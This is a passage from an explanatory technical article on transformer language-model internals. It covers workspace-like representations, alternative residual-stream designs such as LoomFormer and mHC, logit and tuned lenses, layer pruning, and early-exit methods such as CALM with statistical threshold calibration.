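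The 25 directions don't amount to 25 separate ideas. For a more meaningful count, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked after each word which of the list's words ranked among the top 25 in the readout. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were present somewhere in the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was present after the first few, including animals the model had not yet read. The model was apparently holding the category, which the lens displayed as many individual animals. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

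Humans can keep about three or four items in working memory, but this is only loosely comparable to a model's limit, which applies to one position. The model can also use attention to read earlier positions, whose content doesn't fade as human memories do. The limit therefore matters most when the model has to combine several items in a single forward pass. For example, Sonnet 4.5 could hold two concepts at once, but had trouble solving a multi-step sum while holding another concept.

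Whether several processes can use the same item depends on the item. Gurnee and colleagues replaced one country, month, animal or number word with another and asked four questions about each category, such as a country's capital, language and continent. They used the same swap for all four questions, and it produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept appeared only faintly in the readout. The model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

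### Objections to the workspace interpretation

Anthropic published invited replies from several outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These replications matter because outsiders can't inspect the residual stream of a Claude model.

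The philosophers and AI researchers Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but doubt that these form one cohesive store. Arithmetic and creative writing might each have their own accessible content, with separate mechanisms that hardly affect each other. A method that looks for directions with strong effects on future output would find both kinds of content.

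Gurnee and colleagues found that the next feed-forward step responds up to about ten times as strongly to J-space directions as to random ones, and took this as structural evidence that many components read them. Butlin and colleagues argue that this result is less surprising than it looks, because the lens already selects influential directions. They also find the evidence from the copying heads inconclusive, because the heads' scores are averages and each head might carry only fragments of the J-space.

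The capacity figures may also be too high or too low, because the lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. "Dog" and "DOG" count separately, while a concept that takes several tokens to write may not show up at all. Gurnee and colleagues add that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind the study, are more favourable, but point out that the brain keeps information active through loops between its regions, which a transformer's forward pass lacks. They suggest that successive layers may play a similar role, as they do in step-by-step arithmetic. If so, skipping layers would give a model less time to work on the information it holds.

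These objections are more about how the model organises its content than whether it holds any. The interventions on two-hop questions are still good evidence that a model can compute an unstated result and then use it within a single forward pass. It is less certain that all such results pass through one shared workspace with a fixed capacity.

### Several streams instead of one

At each position, a layer has to fit everything it passes upwards into one vector. Several recent designs add more space or change how layers access the information already there. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026) compare a number of these designs with their own in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention*.

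A standard attention or feed-forward step F updates the stream x by simple addition, x′ = x + F(x). Hyper-connections replace x with several parallel streams, typically four, stacked as the rows of a matrix X. The update becomes

X′ = A X + b F(cᵀX)

The weights in c combine the streams into one vector for F to process, those in b determine how much of the result each stream receives, and the matrix A mixes the streams with each other. These weights can stay fixed after training, or the model can compute them from the streams for each token. With one stream and all weights equal to 1, the update reduces to the standard one. F still runs once on a vector of the usual length, so the arithmetic grows little, but the system has to store and move four times as many numbers between steps.

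The mixing matrix A can cause problems in deep networks because it multiplies old content at every step, whereas plain addition leaves that content unchanged. A 32-layer model has 64 steps, so if each step enlarged the content by 10%, it would end up almost 450 times as large.

DeepSeek's manifold-constrained version, mHC, prevents this by requiring A to be doubly stochastic, meaning no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) moves a tenth of each stream into the other and keeps their sum the same. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the mixing can't amplify the content however many layers there are.

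### Attention over earlier layers

Moonshot's Attention Residuals replace the running sum with the weighted average of earlier outputs mentioned above. With v_i for the output of step i, the input of step l is

x_l = Σ α_i v_i, where α = softmax(q_l · k_1, q_l · k_2, …)

Each reading step has its own learned query vector q_l, which is the same for all tokens. The key k_i comes from the output v_i, so the weights still vary with content.

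The drawback is that storage grows with depth. A model with the same shape as OLMo 2 7B would accumulate 64 outputs of 4,096 numbers each for the token it is processing, or about 262,000 numbers, while a standard transformer keeps only the 4,096 numbers in the current stream.

Skipping a layer would remove its output from the sum and also increase the weight of all the other outputs, because the weights have to add up to 1.

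### Loom attention

In all these designs, a layer adds up the outputs of its attention heads before later layers receive them. A later head can give more weight to layer 5 than to layer 6, but it can't read a single head in layer 5 separately from the others. Xiao and colleagues set out to let later heads read individual earlier heads, through connections that differ for each token.

A table C can describe the connections between heads. Its entry c_ij scales how much of head i's output reaches input j of a later layer, where each head has separate query, key and value inputs. A standard transformer has fixed virtual weights, and for a given token it can only turn whole heads on or off. For example, a head is effectively off when it attends to a token that contributes almost nothing (an attention sink). The table then has the form c_ij = g_i × g′_j, with one factor for the writing head and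 one for the reading input.

Suppose a token requires head 1 to feed input 1 and head 3 to feed input 3, and the virtual weights allow all four connections between these heads and inputs. Both heads and both inputs have to be on, so head 1 also feeds input 3 and head 3 also feeds input 1. The model can't switch off both unwanted connections without losing one of the wanted ones.

The direct solution would let each input attend over all earlier heads, with weights that the model computes for every token. Xiao and colleagues estimate that this would take about 1.5 × n² × L² × D parameters for a model with L layers, n heads per layer and a residual stream of D numbers. For OLMo's dimensions, that is 6.4 billion parameters, nearly as many as the whole model has.

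Loom attention reduces the cost by adding a second, compressed residual stream. This is a matrix M with a fixed number of slots, each as wide as one head's output. Head i adds its output o_i to the slots in proportions given by a key k_i, and input j reads a combination of slots given by a query q_j:

M′ = M + Σ k_i ⊗ o_i

u_j = q_j M = Σ (q_j · k_i) o_i

Here ⊗ means that each slot receives a copy of o_i scaled by the corresponding entry of k_i. The model computes keys and queries from the ordinary stream for each token, so the connections can change between tokens.

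With two slots, head A could write with the key (1, 0) and head B with (0, 1). An input with the query (1, 0) then gets only A's output, and one with (0, 1) gets only B's. If a third head C writes with (0.6, 0.8), the first input gets A's output plus 0.6 times C's. The separation can therefore be exact only if the number of heads writing for a token doesn't exceed the number of slots. Xiao and colleagues normally use twice as many slots as a layer has heads, which is 64 for a model of OLMo's shape. By the last layer, 992 earlier heads could be sharing those slots with the feed-forward steps, which also write to the matrix.

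In the full architecture, LoomFormer, the ordinary stream determines which slots to use and helps determine which tokens to attend to. The content that attention moves between tokens comes only from the matrix.

| Design | Numbers carried per token | For OLMo 2 7B's shape | Wiring rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | D | 4,096 | 1 |
| Hyper-connections, mHC | 4D | 16,384 | 1 |
| Attention Residuals | up to 2LD | 262,144 | 1 |
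| LoomFormer | 3D | 12,288 | 64 |

Wiring rank is the rank of the table C, which limits how freely a design can combine connections. Carrying more numbers doesn't necessarily make the wiring more flexible. Attention Residuals carry over 20 times as many numbers as LoomFormer but have a wiring rank of 1. Xiao and colleagues also prove that if the keys and queries were the same for every token, LoomFormer would be equivalent to a standard transformer with a wider stream. In theory, then, its added flexibility comes from choosing the slots separately for each token.

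In its developers' experiments, LoomFormer needed 2.0–3.7% more operations than a standard transformer and performed as well as standard transformers trained with over three times the compute. It also matched hyper-connections, mHC, Attention Residuals and MUDDFormer (an earlier design by members of the same group) trained with about 1.7 to 2.8 times the compute. The developers also built versions of Pythia-2.8B, a public model with 2.8 billion parameters, and trained them on the same 300 billion tokens. Averaged over ten tasks, the loom version's improvement over the original was about 1.6 times the mHC version's. The loom version matched Pythia-12B without examples in the prompt and outperformed it with five. These are large gains for so little extra computation, but they come from the design's own developers, and results at 2.8 billion parameters may not carry over to models many times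 larger.

Xiao and colleagues found a possible reason in the deeper layers, where the loom version kept more than three times as many heads away from attention sinks as either Pythia or the mHC version. Many deep heads in a standard model thus seem to do little for a given token. One could try to save compute by skipping these heads, but loom attention instead gives them useful information to read.

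Like MUDDPythia, these designs run every layer for every token, so none of them varies compute per token. They could also make early exit harder to add. In LoomFormer, each attention step also mixes in the previous token's matrix from the same layer. If that token had exited before that layer, its matrix would be missing, along with the usual keys and values.

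## When a prediction settles, and what the later layers still do

The settling layer is the first layer after which the model's top token no longer changes. One can find it by decoding the residual stream after every layer and recording the top token each time. This requires running every layer, so it shows where a model could have stopped, but a running system can't use it to decide when to stop.

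### Decoding an unfinished prediction

In a model with L layers, the scores for the next token depend on the stream after layer ℓ and on everything the remaining layers add to it:

final scores = W_U × norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ+1 + … + F_L)

Here each F is the combined output of one layer's attention and feed-forward steps, while h_ℓ and W_U are the stream and the output matrix, as before. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, simply leaves out the remaining layers:

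logit lens scores = W_U × norm(h_ℓ)

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement for these outputs. If the later layers add roughly the same vector every time, the model may rely on it. Their tuned lens therefore adds a constant vector b_ℓ, and uses a matrix A_ℓ to convert the stream from the form it has at layer ℓ to the form the output matrix expects:

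tuned lens scores = W_U × norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

They leave the model unchanged and train A_ℓ and b_ℓ separately for each layer, so that the lens's distribution q comes as close as possible to the model's final distribution p. The measure of closeness is the KL divergence, summed over all vocabulary entries v:

KL = Σ p(v) × log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are equal. If the next token follows p, the divergence equals the average increase in prediction loss, in bits, from using q instead of p.

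Take a made-up model with eight layers and only four tokens in its vocabulary, which has to continue "She moved from Rome to". A lens gives these readings:

| Layer | Top token | Paris | London | the | a | KL from final (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.74 |
| 2 | the | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 2.69 |
| 3 | Paris | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
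| 4 | London | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 5 | Paris | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.13 |
| 6 | Paris | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 7 | Paris | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 8 | Paris | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |

"Paris" first becomes the top token at layer 3. "London" replaces it at layer 4, but "Paris" returns at layer 5 and stays on top, so the settling layer is 5. The KL column shows that layer 4 is much closer to the final distribution than layer 5, even though its top token is wrong.

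### How a lens can mislead

The logit lens can give the wrong token when directions in the residual stream change meaning with depth. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the output matrix maps the first to "Paris" and the second to "London". The model stores the two the other way round until layer 6 swaps them. If the stream after layer 5 is (0, 3), the model will predict "Paris", but the logit lens gives "London". A tuned lens can learn the swap as the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

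The logit lens has similar problems on real models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21, but did get them from the tuned lens. In two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token at more than half the layers was often the input token. The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens over others. Averaged over many texts, its distribution for GPT-Neo-2.7B was 4 to 5 bits away from the final layer's at most depths. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by 0.0068 bits.

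A tuned lens has the opposite weakness, because it may do work that the model hasn't done yet. In the two-axis example, it swaps the axes one layer before the model does. A reading of "Paris" at layer 5 shows only that a simple map can extract "Paris" from the stream, not that the model has already formed that prediction. Belrose and colleagues limit the problem by restricting the lens to a matrix and a constant and training it on the model's own output. A lens trained on the true next token could learn to make predictions that the model itself wouldn't. They also found that the directions with the most influence on the lens tend to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output. This tendency makes the tuned lens more trustworthy but doesn't validate each individual reading.

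### What a settled top token leaves open

Arguments for skipping layers can easily conflate three claims: the top token is settled, the later layers change nothing that matters for this token, and the later layers are useless. In the example, the top token is settled from layer 5 onward.

If the system always takes the top token, it writes "Paris" whether it stops at layer 5 or runs to the end, so layers 6 to 8 make no difference to this token. They do matter if the system samples from the distribution, because they raise the probability of "London" from 5% to 35%, correcting an overconfident prediction without ever changing the top token.

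Even if the system always takes the top token, those layers may still be useful at later positions. Suppose layer 7 records at this position that the woman has left Rome, and the model later attends to this record to answer "Which city did she leave?" Skipping layer 7 would not change the prediction "Paris", but it would spoil the later answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did arithmetic while copying an unrelated sentence, which shows that extra work can happen at an easy position, whether or not anything later uses it.

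Stopping at a layer is also different from skipping one. Stopping at layer 5 and decoding with the same lens must give "Paris", because the lens already read "Paris" there. Skipping layer 6 and then running layers 7 and 8 gives those two layers an input they don't normally receive. Their output can't be predicted from the table, so finding it requires running the model with layer 6 skipped.

### Guesses, function words and facts

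*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers gave each model the beginnings of Wikipedia paragraphs and sorted the top token at every layer by how common it is. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top tokens at layer 1, but only about a third of the final predictions. Nearly 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer. When the layer 1 prediction was a rare token, it almost always changed.

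Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine using the context. The logit lens suggests the opposite, with rare tokens ranked highest in the early layers, but they attribute this to its failure to decode those layers. To check whether the tuned lens simply prefers common tokens, they retrained it with the influence of "the" on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers.

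This makes a training artefact less likely, but it doesn't show whether the model itself is guessing. If a lens can't extract useful information from the stream, its best output is the average prediction, which is dominated by common words. A top reading of "the" at layer 1 could therefore mean that the model has guessed "the" or that it has no prediction yet. In either case, there is little reason to exit that early.

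The depth a prediction needs depends on the kind of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top-ranked token at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first ranked top closer to layer 20. Gupta and colleagues found the same ordering when they measured the last layer at which a token reached its rank, instead of the first, which is closer to the settling layer.

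These averages group tokens by the model's final prediction, but a system deciding whether to stop at layer 5 has only the current guess. "The" reaches the top early partly because early layers rank it first by default, even at positions where the final prediction is something else. In Pythia-6.9B, a common token was the top guess at layer 1 in about three-quarters of positions, and about a fifth of those guesses matched the final prediction. Only around 15% of all positions therefore had an early guess that was both common and correct. The flip rate falls with depth, but a system would need evidence besides the token itself to tell which guesses will last.

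Factual answers take more layers to settle. Gupta and colleagues tested models on factual questions from MQuAKE and kept those that the models answered correctly. One-token answers first became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. For answers of several tokens, the first token needed about 25 layers in both models, but later tokens needed far fewer. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token appeared at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. For example, "City" is easy to predict once the model has written "New York". When the models answered incorrectly, the first token of a longer answer took no more layers than a one-token answer, but the later tokens still tended to appear in earlier layers.

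On multiple-choice questions, by contrast, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) rise to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the later layers choose between them. On exam questions the top option kept changing. On a sentiment task, "positive" was ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two phases without the lens, by copying the stream from a sentiment question into the model's run on an exam question. The model still answered with one of the exam's letters when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers.

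The lens's estimate of where one phase ends and the other begins matched this experiment in three of the models but not in Llama 3 8B. In that model's middle layers, the lens kept ranking "neutral" among the top answers, although it wasn't one of the options.

Answers that need several steps can settle later still, like the sum that Claude Opus 4.5 completed only in its final layers.

### Four proposed stages of inference

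Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose an account of what happens before and after a prediction forms. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on a million tokens of text. They divide the forward pass into four stages:

1. Detokenization: attention combines neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention heads in these layers look mostly at the few tokens just before the current one.
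2. Feature engineering: the model works out properties of the text, such as sentiment or the facts about a named person. The logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.
3. Prediction ensembling: from around the middle of the network, many neurons together turn these properties into scores for specific tokens. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become more common and peak at about 85% of the depth.
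4. Residual sharpening: in the last layers, neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them.

The last stage matters most for settled predictions. In some of the Pythia models, the next-token distribution became less certain in the final layers. Lad and colleagues suggest that the suppressing neurons reduce the model's confidence in overconfident predictions. The last three layers do the same in the made-up table.

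They also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can happen at once, and that averages over a million tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token. The stages are therefore a rough guide to what a typical token loses when it stops early. A token that stops at 60% of the depth would miss much of the work that turns properties of the text into a prediction, and nearly all of the final adjustment.

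### Removing, swapping and repeating layers

Lad and colleagues tested which layers a model needs by deleting one layer at a time, or swapping two neighbours, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original's top predictions. But deleting or swapping the first layer severely damaged the predictions. In the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one, so their function seems to depend only partly on their order.

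Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections make a network behave partly like a group of shallower networks whose outputs are added together, so that losing one does little damage. If so, deleting one layer at a time gives little evidence of how many layers could be removed at once, since each deletion leaves the other layers in place.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, altered longer stretches of layers. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and tested it on science exam questions, common sense, word prediction and mathematical word problems. They compared several ways of treating the middle layers:

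- **Skipping** them caused a gradual decline as the number of missing layers grew. Models with 13 and 70 billion parameters declined at a similar rate when they lost the same share of their layers.
- **Reversing or shuffling** them did less damage than skipping, and a random order was better than the exact reverse.
- **Running them side by side** on the same input and averaging their outputs also beat skipping, except on the mathematical problems.
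- **Repeating** the middlemost layer in place of its neighbours was worst of all, and scores soon dropped to the level of random guessing.

Skipping and repeating remove the same layers, so any difference between their results comes from the repetition. Sun and colleagues found that the middle layers use a similar representation of the text, which is why a layer can work with input from two layers back. But the middle layers are not redundant, because each changes the residual stream in its own way. Applying one layer's change repeatedly pushes the stream away from anything the later layers received in training. Models trained to repeat their layers are a different case.

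Reasoning and mathematics suffered most from nearly every alteration. In one example, Llama 2 had to add up the cost of three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes. With three middle layers running in parallel, it set up the right calculations but worked out 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 and 42 × 3 as 142, while the unaltered model correctly got 49.50 and 126. It then added its subtotals incorrectly too. A test that checked only whether the text made sense, or whether the method was right, would have missed these errors.

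The same gap appears when researchers prune models by permanently removing layers. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Andrey Gromov and colleagues could remove half of a model's layers without significant loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but not without significant loss on mathematics. Their paper, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), is often cited as evidence that deep layers do little. Sun and colleagues describe a similar finding about Shortened LLaMA, another pruning method from 2024. The pruned models got worse at factual questions and at writing long answers, and retraining didn't restore what they had lost.

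Multiple-choice tests miss such losses because each question needs only one correct token, chosen from a handful of options. A written solution needs many correct tokens in a row. If pruning adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a one-token answer is hardly affected, but a 100-token solution has only a 37% chance of avoiding such a mistake.

Choosing which layers to remove is also difficult. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores each layer by the similarity between the stream before and after it, and deletes the layers that change it least. It reports better results than earlier, more complicated pruning methods. But similarity is a crude guide to importance. If the stream has a length of 100 and a layer adds a vector of length 5 at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between input and output is 0.999, even if the added vector determines the answer. Csordás and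 colleagues measured similarities close to 1 between most neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B.

Whether a layer looks redundant also depends on how redundancy is measured. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of vision models, notes that research on language models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, has often found the most redundancy in the middle-to-late layers. It also cites a 2026 result that the layers identified as redundant in Llama and Qwen can change substantially with the objective used to select them. A layer that is dispensable for one task can be necessary for another, which is a reason to decide token by token instead of pruning once, and to distrust any list of unneeded layers based on a single test.

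### What late layers do for this token and for later ones

Csordás and colleagues separated a layer's effect on the current prediction from its effect on the tokens that follow. They ran the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed each later layer's output and the final probabilities.

For the current token, skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one, but it had little effect on what the following layers added to the residual stream. Late layers thus seem to make important adjustments that hardly depend on each other. This is consistent with the logit lens results, in which the distribution moved steadily closer to the final one from about the middle of the network, and the top five tokens increasingly matched the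 model's.

One experiment measured each layer's effect on later tokens by skipping the layer only up to a certain position and looking at the positions after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network barely changed those later positions, apart from a few layers at the very top. For the model and problems tested, the late layers mostly refine the current prediction and write little that later tokens use.

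This is almost the opposite of the worry that layers which seem finished with a token still store information for others. Layer 7 could keep a record of Rome, as in the invented case, but late layers in Llama 3.1 70B don't seem to do much of this. They mainly adjust the current token's probabilities, and a stable top token can hide those changes.

The two results differ in strength because Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect over all positions and problems, not the average. They chose the maximum because some late layers may be needed only rarely. If the largest effect on later tokens is small, the late layers mattered little for later tokens anywhere in the sample. But a large maximum effect on the current token could come from a single difficult digit, while every other token could have done without the layer. Variable compute would save a lot in that case and very little if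 most tokens needed the layer, and we can't tell from the maximum which is true. The experiment also skipped one layer at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when a token skips the entire second half.

The drop in the second half was less pronounced in the Qwen 3 models. In the largest one tested, which has 32 billion parameters, early layers mostly collected information without building on what earlier positions had computed, and the model began to combine information across positions only at around layer 40. Stopping a token at half depth in that model could deprive later tokens of much more information than it would in Llama.

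Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems make a model rely more on its later layers. They summarised each run in a depth score,

depth score = Σ ℓ × e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

where e_ℓ measures how much skipping layer ℓ affects later positions. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. It did not rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts that a question required the model to combine. They conclude that the models apply a fixed amount of processing whatever the problem.

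That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The score covered 20 examples per difficulty level and ignored effects on the current token, which account for most of what the late layers do. The conclusion also fits poorly with the work on Claude, where intermediate results appeared in sequence at increasing depth. Gupta and colleagues found that depth differed clearly between kinds of token. These findings are compatible if difficulty affects when a particular token's prediction forms, but not which layers pass information to the tokens after it.

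The transformer architecture doesn't seem to force a fixed depth. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic, and these models used more layers for later steps of a calculation. An existing Llama model fine-tuned on the same kind of problems hardly changed its use of depth. The researchers inspected these cases by hand, so the evidence is only suggestive.

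### Effective depth, and attempts to raise it

If late layers contribute little that other layers build on, a model's effective depth is smaller than its number of layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* found that models throughout the Qwen 2.5 family, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, underuse their depth across different kinds of training and tasks. It also reports that its measures of effective depth are somewhat unstable, especially the two based on the logit lens.

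Across 132 open base models, Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models still scored better after controlling for the widths of the residual stream and feed-forward sublayers. They also trained linear maps from the internal states of a small Qwen 2.5 model to those of a larger one, and found that layers at the same relative depth corresponded best. The larger model apparently spreads similar processing over more, smaller steps, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

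One explanation for weak late layers is the "curse of depth". *Void in Language Models* (2025) summarises it as a side effect of normalising the stream before each step, which stabilises training, but the accompanying growth of the stream can leave late layers passing on their input almost unchanged, so they also contribute little during training. On this account, some late layers do little because the design made them hard to train, rather than because most tokens are easy.

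The company Q Labs wants to fix this by making models use more of their depth. In *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026), it proposes a measure based on the logit lens. The measure finds the layer where the KL divergence from the final distribution is largest, then takes the first layer after it where the divergence is at most some threshold ε:

d_lens = the first layer ℓ after the peak with KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) ≤ ε

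In the made-up table, the peak is at layer 2. With ε = 0.2 bits, d_lens is 4, where the top token is still "London". With ε = 0.1 bits, it is 7, two layers after "Paris" settles. Unlike the settling layer, d_lens takes the whole distribution into account, but it depends on the threshold ε and doesn't require the divergence to stay low afterwards.

This measure also inherits the faults of the logit lens. A model that keeps its predictions in a form the lens decodes poorly until the last few layers, as GPT-Neo seems to, would get a high score without doing more computation. Vegesna and Dahal say that only "imperfect proxies" for computational depth exist, but that this one works well in practice.

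To raise it, they add layers partway through training and use a "boundary operator", which normalises the residual stream at intervals and adds back the output of an earlier layer. The company that developed the method reports that its models reach the same loss as a standard transformer with 1.6 times less compute at a training budget of 10²⁰ operations, and projects a factor of 3.1 at 10²⁶. The projection extends a curve over six orders of magnitude and depends on a small difference between two fitted exponents, 0.1112 and 0.1168. If the true difference were half as large, the projected factor would be about 2.2.

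Evidence that layers are underused can support skipping them, as others argue, or training the model to use them better, as the proposal suggests. If such training succeeds, predictions will probably settle later, and a system that stops tokens early will have fewer layers to skip.

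## Early exit: stopping a token before the last layer

Early exit lets a token leave the network as soon as its prediction seems settled. The system decodes the residual stream after an intermediate layer, writes the resulting token and skips the layers above. This saves compute without harming the text only if four premises hold:

1. A readout can decode the intermediate stream into the token that the full model would have produced.
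2. The system can detect that the prediction has settled without running the remaining layers.
3. Later tokens don't need what the skipped layers would have computed.
4. Skipping those layers saves time.

The evidence on settling layers comes from runs through every layer, so it supports the first premise for many tokens but not the second. The third and fourth premises depend on the KV cache and batching, and matter only if the first two hold.

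### From image classifiers to text

BranchyNet (2016) added small classifiers to the intermediate layers of an image network, so that the network could classify easy images without running the remaining layers. Li and colleagues trace the idea from BranchyNet to transformers through two other vision designs, MSDNet and Shallow-Deep Networks. Work on Shallow-Deep Networks also introduced the term "overthinking" for when a network keeps running layers after an early one already has enough information to answer.

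Two systems from 2020 applied early exit to BERT, a transformer often used to classify text. DeeBERT stops at the first intermediate classifier whose output has low entropy, meaning that a few answers hold most of the probability. PABEE stops once a set number of consecutive classifiers agree. In the made-up table for "She moved from Rome to", PABEE's rule would stop at layer 2 with "the" if it required two layers to agree, and at layer 7 with "Paris", two layers after the prediction settled, if it required three.

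*ADEPT* (Yoo, Malla and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for early-exit systems. On a sentiment task, F-PABEE, a later version of PABEE, scored 92.3% with about half the computation, compared with 91.3% for the full model, so overthinking may do some harm as well as waste computation. With a quarter of the computation, F-PABEE scored 80.5%.

A fair test of early exit also includes a smaller model that runs all its layers on every text, such as DistilBERT, a compressed BERT. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, DistilBERT scored 78.6% with 40% less computation. DeeBERT and PABEE scored only slightly higher. DeeBERT reached 79.2% with 37% less computation, and PABEE reached 78.9% with 52% less. F-PABEE did clearly better, at 83.9% with 53% less, though these numbers come from different papers.

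Early exit requires one decision per text in a classifier but one per token in a model that generates text, where each token becomes part of the input for the next. The Depth-Adaptive Transformer (2020) introduced per-token exits for translation, and the best-known later system builds on it.

### How CALM decides when to stop

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, or CALM, worked with Google's T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Their version has eight decoder layers, and only these can exit early. They first trained the model so that one shared output matrix could decode every layer, by minimising a weighted sum of the prediction losses L_i at all layers:

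total loss = Σ ω_i L_i, where ω_i = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

With eight layers, the last one gets 22% of the weight and the first under 3%. When the model writes a token, it computes a confidence score c_i after each layer and stops at the first layer where c_i ≥ λ, the exit threshold. Schuster and colleagues compared three scores:

- **Softmax margin:** the probability of the top token minus that of the runner-up. It requires decoding the stream at every layer.
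- **State similarity:** the cosine similarity between the stream after layer i and after layer i − 1. It needs no training and almost no arithmetic.
- **Exit classifier:** a linear layer trained to predict whether the top token after layer i matches the last layer's. It is also cheap.

For the eight layers of the made-up table, the softmax margins are 0.30, 0.64, 0.05, 0.30, 0.85, 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.6, the model stops at layer 2 and outputs "the". With a threshold of 0.8, it stops at layer 5 and correctly outputs "Paris". With a threshold of 0.9, it never stops early, although the top token settled at layer 5. The margin measures confidence, not whether the top token will change in later layers, so the threshold has to compensate for the difference.

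Mistakes near the start of a text do more damage, because more tokens follow them. Schuster and colleagues therefore let the threshold fall as the text grows:

λ_t = 0.9 λ + 0.1 e^(−τt/N)

Here t is the token's position, N is the maximum output length, and τ sets how fast the threshold falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold starts at 0.82 and ends at about 0.72. On news summaries, lowering a constant threshold in steps of 0.01 led to a sudden loss of more than 10 points in similarity to the full model's text. The falling threshold allowed several intermediate compromises.

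### Calibrating the threshold

To choose λ, Schuster and colleagues use Learn then Test, a statistical method that treats every candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The user sets a tolerance δ for how much the early-exit text may differ from the full model's on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an accepted risk ε of exceeding it. The procedure then runs n calibration prompts at a high threshold, measures the average difference Ê, and computes

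p = exp(−2n × max(0, δ − Ê)²)

which bounds the probability of measuring so small a difference if the true average were above δ. If p ≤ ε, the threshold passes and the procedure tries the next lower one. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

Suppose δ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000, and the measured differences at thresholds of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07. The first two thresholds pass. The third fails because its p-value of 0.17 is above ε, even though 0.07 is below the tolerance δ, so λ is 0.90. With only 100 prompts, no threshold could pass at this tolerance, even one that produced no differences. Schuster and colleagues use a tighter formula in practice. If no threshold passes, the system runs the full model.

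The resulting guarantee is

P( expected difference ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability is over the draw of calibration prompts. A second version uses reference answers and limits how much worse than the full model the early-exit text may score against them. Both assume that calibration prompts and later prompts are independent draws from the same distribution. Both also limit only an average, so a single text can still be much worse, and they protect only what the chosen measure captures.

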